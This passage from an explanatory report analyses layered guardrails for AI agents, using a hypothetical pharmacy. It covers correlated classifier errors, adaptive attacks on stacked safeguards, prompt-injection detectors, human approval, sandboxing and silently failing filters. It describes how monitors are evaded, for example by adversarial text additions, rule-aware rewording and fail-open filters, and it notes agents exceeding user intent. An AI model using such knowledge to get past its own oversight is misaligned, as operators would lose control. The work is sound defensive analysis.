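Programs written by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently, as software engineers once hoped they would. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million test inputs. Twenty-three versions were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed, far more than independent failures would have produced.

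Two classifiers that share no code or training data can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each misses 5% of the easy violations, which make up nine tenths of the total, and 55% of the hard ones, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, about 3.3% of violations get past both (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²), compared with 1% if their errors were independent overall.

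Besides failing on the same hard inputs, language models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If the pharmacy buys the best classifier from each of three vendors, their errors could therefore overlap more than it expects.

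Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, their votes are worth this many independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

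With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the formula gives 2.18. It levels off at 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. On this test the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

Other panels lost independence in the same way. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten openly available judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Repeated votes from a single model add even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes from the same small model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. These studies mostly tested how well models judge answers, and their panels decided by vote, whereas any one of the pharmacy's filters can block on its own. They are therefore good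 evidence that models share errors, but weaker evidence about how many attacks a particular set of filters would miss.

Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from hard inputs, partly because they measure difficulty in different ways. Kohli measured it by disagreement among people, which explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved. Studies that measure difficulty by how models behave find a much larger share. Buying a different model might help the pharmacy if the overlap comes from shared training data, but if some messages are hard for anything that reads text, the pharmacy needs a control that doesn't depend on reading them.

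### Guardrails tested together

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested both kinds of combination on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a guardrail should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for patterns. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Combination | Missed separately | Would miss together if independent | Missed together |
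|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rule list was a slightly worse filter than the second judge and a much better partner. Yang expresses this as a number of equivalent independent layers. If the layers together miss a share P, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, then

equivalent layers = ln P / ln g

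The two judges count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules plus one judge count as about 2.1. By the same formula, the pharmacy's three classifiers, which share a fifth of their misses, count as about 1.7.

Improving a layer's own score did not make it add more protection to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule list's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, when Yang counted a request for human review as a miss. But three judges together could already catch every extra action that the improved list caught.

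Yang detected no link between the errors of the rules and those of the judges, but had too little data to establish that they were independent. The tests also included no adaptive attacker, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rule list missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection that covered subjects it had no rules for. At that rate, even if its errors were independent of the judges' errors, it would still let through about half of the harmful actions the judges missed.

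In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used an automated attacker that adjusted its attempts to each defence. They protected a small open model with seven safeguards, including a guard model (a classifier with 8 billion parameters), filters based on simple properties of the text, and probes of the model's internal state. Attacks on the unprotected model succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model alone cut this to 3%, one other safeguard cut it to 65%, and the remaining five made no detectable difference.

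The researchers then attacked the safeguards as one system. Without the guard model, attacks succeeded on 57% of the harmful requests, compared with the 47% they had estimated from separate tests. For that estimate, they had counted the requests that an attacker could get past every safeguard when each was tested alone, possibly with a different wording each time. In the assembled system, a single wording has to pass every safeguard, but some safeguards also change the text or the model's behaviour, which affects what the later ones receive. Separate tests therefore can't predict whether the combined success rate will be higher or lower than the estimate.

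False refusals rose more than expected too. The researchers tested each safeguard separately on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, and 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. The target was an old and weakly protected model, so the percentages won't apply to the pharmacy. A second attack method, with a much smaller search budget, raised the guard model's miss rate from 3% to 19%, so the effectiveness of even the best layer depended on the attack method.

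Combining different models can add protection, however. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) asked models to approve or reject changes to computer systems. An agent that reviewed its own proposal approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and a panel that used a single model approved 21.0%. A panel of different models approved 0.3% and wrongly rejected 3.1% of the safe changes.

The mixed panel's members differed in more than their models. Each acted as a specialist, such as a security auditor or a database administrator, and could read its own selection of the system's records. Some could veto a change. When He and Yu gave every member the same generic role, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%. The cases were synthetic and the researchers were testing their own system, so 0.3% is probably optimistic. But the size of the effect suggests that what a checker looks for and what it can read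 may matter at least as much as who trained it.

### Checks that use the same information

Ray explains why adding more checks of the same text eventually stops helping. Suppose that 4% of violating messages and 3% of acceptable ones consist of the question "What is the most I can take?" A check that reads only the message can't tell the violating ones from the acceptable ones. Blocking them all adds 3 percentage points to the false-block rate, allowing them all adds 4 points to the miss rate, and blocking some at random trades one error for the other. Ten classifiers that read only the message have the same limit, however their votes are combined.

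The best possible rule compares how common each piece of information is in the two groups:

L(x) = probability of x among violating messages / probability of x among acceptable messages

For the question about the dose, L is 4/3. The rule blocks any message with L above a cut-off, and may have to choose at random when L equals the cut-off. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no other rule with the same miss rate has fewer false blocks. Ray applies this to guardrails. Classifiers that all read the message together form one rule based on the message, so they can't do better than the best such rule.

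Now suppose the check can also use prescription records. If 90% of the acceptable questioners have a prescription and only 10% of the others do, the pharmacy can block the question only for customers without one. This adds 0.3 points to the false-block rate and 0.4 to the miss rate, a tenth of what the pharmacy had to accept with the text-only check. Extra information doesn't always help this much. Ray proves only that it can't make the best available trade-off worse.

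Real classifiers fall well short of that best rule, so adding a second classifier can help. Of the prompt-injection detectors that Liu tested, PIGuard did well on BIPIA but badly on AgentDojo, and Horizon-Labs did the reverse. An operator who blocked text whenever either detector flagged it would catch at least 95.1% of the attacks on BIPIA and 82.2% on AgentDojo, with a false-block rate between 1% and 2% at the thresholds Liu used. Each detector makes up for a weakness in the other's training, so a second classifier reading the same text will help less as classifiers improve.

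The theorem also assumes that the messages stay the same whatever the check does, but an attacker changes them. In one of Ray's tests, the same short addition to the text raised the miss rates of eight of eleven judges by 20 to 60 percentage points, a deliberate common-cause failure.

### Four combinations

Using three classifiers from one vendor is the weakest way to get three layers. Yang tested three judges from the same company, which separately missed 10.5%, 10.5% and 17.0% of harmful actions. Independent judges with those rates would together miss about 0.2%, but these three missed 4.6%, about as much as one and a half independent layers would. Replacing one of them with another company's model brought no clear advantage. Three classifiers from one vendor can also share an update, an outage or a misleading label on a settings page. Yang's three judges together still beat the best single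 judge in the set, so the pharmacy would gain some protection, but it would pay for three checks on every message.

An output classifier can catch harm that an input classifier misses, because a vague question may produce a plainly dangerous answer. The output classifier works better if it can also read the question, as Anthropic found when it replaced its separate classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. If the input and output classifiers use the same model, they are open to the same failures. For example, a customer who writes in Polish will probably get an answer in Polish, a language that both classifiers may handle poorly.

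A classifier and egress control fail for very different reasons. Egress control doesn't interpret text, so rewording a message won't get past it. But the pair gives the pharmacy two layers only for some harms:

| Harm | Content classifier | Egress control | Other useful layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat explains how to abuse a medicine | Often stops it | No effect | Model trained to refuse |
| Ordering agent sends the customer list to a stranger | May miss it | Stops it unless the route is permitted | No access to the list |
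| Ordering agent buys far too much of a medicine | Probably misses it | No effect | Cap on orders, manager's approval |

The pharmacy should therefore count its layers separately for each harm. Against dangerous advice in the web chat, it has only the classifier and whatever the model learned in training, however many other security products it runs. It should also look for single failures that could disable different kinds of control. If the gateway both runs the classifier and enforces the network rules, a malicious release like the one in the LiteLLM attack could switch off both.

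### A person as a layer

A manager can use knowledge that no classifier has, so human approval seems like the most independent layer. But the 93% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't measure how many harmful actions they stopped. If the ordering agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and managers reject 70, those 70 could include all ten harmful requests or none of them. If managers rejected at random, they would stop fewer than one harmful request on average.

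The pharmacy can measure this layer's miss rate by mixing test requests that managers should reject, such as an order to an invented supplier, in with the real ones. The miss rate is the share of test requests that managers approve. The pharmacy should make sure that approving one has no effect, and it should run the test on an ordinary busy day.

A manager who reads only the agent's summary isn't independent of the agent, since an injection can distort the summary too. The request for approval also has to come before the action it covers. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the program asked the user whether to trust a folder. In one case, settings stored in the folder started a command while the program was still loading. Anthropic fixed the flaws by postponing such steps until the user had agreed.

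The reviewer also has to understand the request. Anthropic relied on approvals in Claude Code because most of its users are developers who can read commands. It didn't expect office workers to judge those commands, so Claude Cowork puts firmer limits on what the agent can reach. Experienced developers approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. This approach works only if they are watching and can tell that something has gone wrong.

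Some systems count an action as safe once they have passed it to a person. One of Yang's judges asked for human review in 47 of the 560 harmful cases. Its miss rate was 1.4% if reviewers stopped all 47 actions, and 9.8% if they stopped none. A pharmacy that buys such a judge has to supply attentive reviewers to get the lower rate.

### Layers in Anthropic's products

Anthropic sorts its defences for agents into three groups. Controls on the environment limit what an agent can reach, defences in the model influence what the agent tends to do, and controls on external content limit the tools and data attackers could use to influence the agent. Anthropic recommends starting with the environment, because anything that depends on a model's judgment will sometimes fail.

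The agent's environment differs between products. In Claude's web application, the agent runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and can't reach the user's files. Claude Code works on the developer's own computer, where a sandbox lets it read files but write only inside the project folder. Cowork's virtual machine can access only the folders the user has selected.

The layers are meant to make up for each other's limits. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to approve commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of cases where the agent goes further than the user wanted. That miss rate would be high if the classifier were the only safeguard, but inside a sandbox, a wrongly approved command still can't write outside the project folder or open a network connection that the sandbox denies.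 Anthropic therefore describes auto mode as one layer and not a substitute for the sandbox.

One layer can also interfere with another. Cowork's virtual machine isolated the agent from the rest of the computer, but it also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their employees' machines. Anthropic now lets administrators export logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. Cowork also became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside it and left only the code execution inside.

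Anthropic found that widely used components held up better than those it had built itself. The isolation software in Cowork worked as intended, while the company's own proxy let data out through an approved address. The pharmacy should expect any gateway it writes itself to be weaker too, and test it most thoroughly.

### Faults that other layers hide

Two writers on industrial accidents doubted that more safeguards always make a system safer. Perrow (1984) argued in *Normal Accidents* that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways nobody foresees, and that safety devices add to the complexity. Rasmussen (1997) argued in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* that with defence in depth, the loss of one defence has no visible effect because others back it up, so an organisation under pressure to save money can let its defences decay one at a time.

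For example, if the pharmacy's three classifiers make independent errors, they let through one of the 1,000 violating messages each day. If one classifier silently stops working, ten get through, and nobody is likely to notice nine more among a million messages. If a second one stops, 100 get through. Silent failure is a realistic worry because Microsoft's filter and Google's Model Armor can both let requests through when the check is unavailable.

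People may also take less care when they expect another layer to catch their mistakes, as the developers at M.I.T. did when they trusted the network's checks. The security team might think it sensible to relax a threshold because managers have to approve large orders, while the managers might think it sensible to approve them quickly because the classifier has already checked them.

Good overall results can hide layers that were weak from the start. Alotaibi and Ahmed's complete system of seven safeguards let through only about 2% of attacks, but the guard model alone let through 3%, a difference too small for the test to confirm. If an update had broken the guard model, the other six safeguards would have let through 57%.

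The usual reply to Rasmussen is to test each layer alone and raise an alert when one fails. In a test environment, the security team can switch off every layer but one and send a phrase that the remaining layer should block. The frequency of these tests makes a large difference. Suppose a classifier with a 10% miss rate fails silently once a year, at a random time, and stays broken until the next test. With one test a year, it is broken for half the year on average, so its overall miss rate is 55%. With a daily test, the rate stays close to 10%.

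When classifiers run in a row on live traffic, the second receives only what the first has allowed, so the logs don't show how far their decisions overlap. To measure the overlap, the pharmacy can run all its classifiers on a small random sample of messages, without letting the extra verdicts affect customers, and have people label some of the results. It should also record which model version gave each verdict. Yang requested one model and received a different version in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those, only the version recorded with each call revealed the change.

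Testing layers separately addresses Rasmussen's concern better than Perrow's, because some failures appear only when the layers work together, such as the refusal of 23 harmless prompts that no safeguard had refused on its own. The pharmacy also has to test the assembled system and be willing to remove layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards as working systems, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger safeguard did alone. If the pharmacy finds a pair like that, removing the weaker filter will not measurably reduce protection, and the system may wrongly refuse fewer customers' questions.
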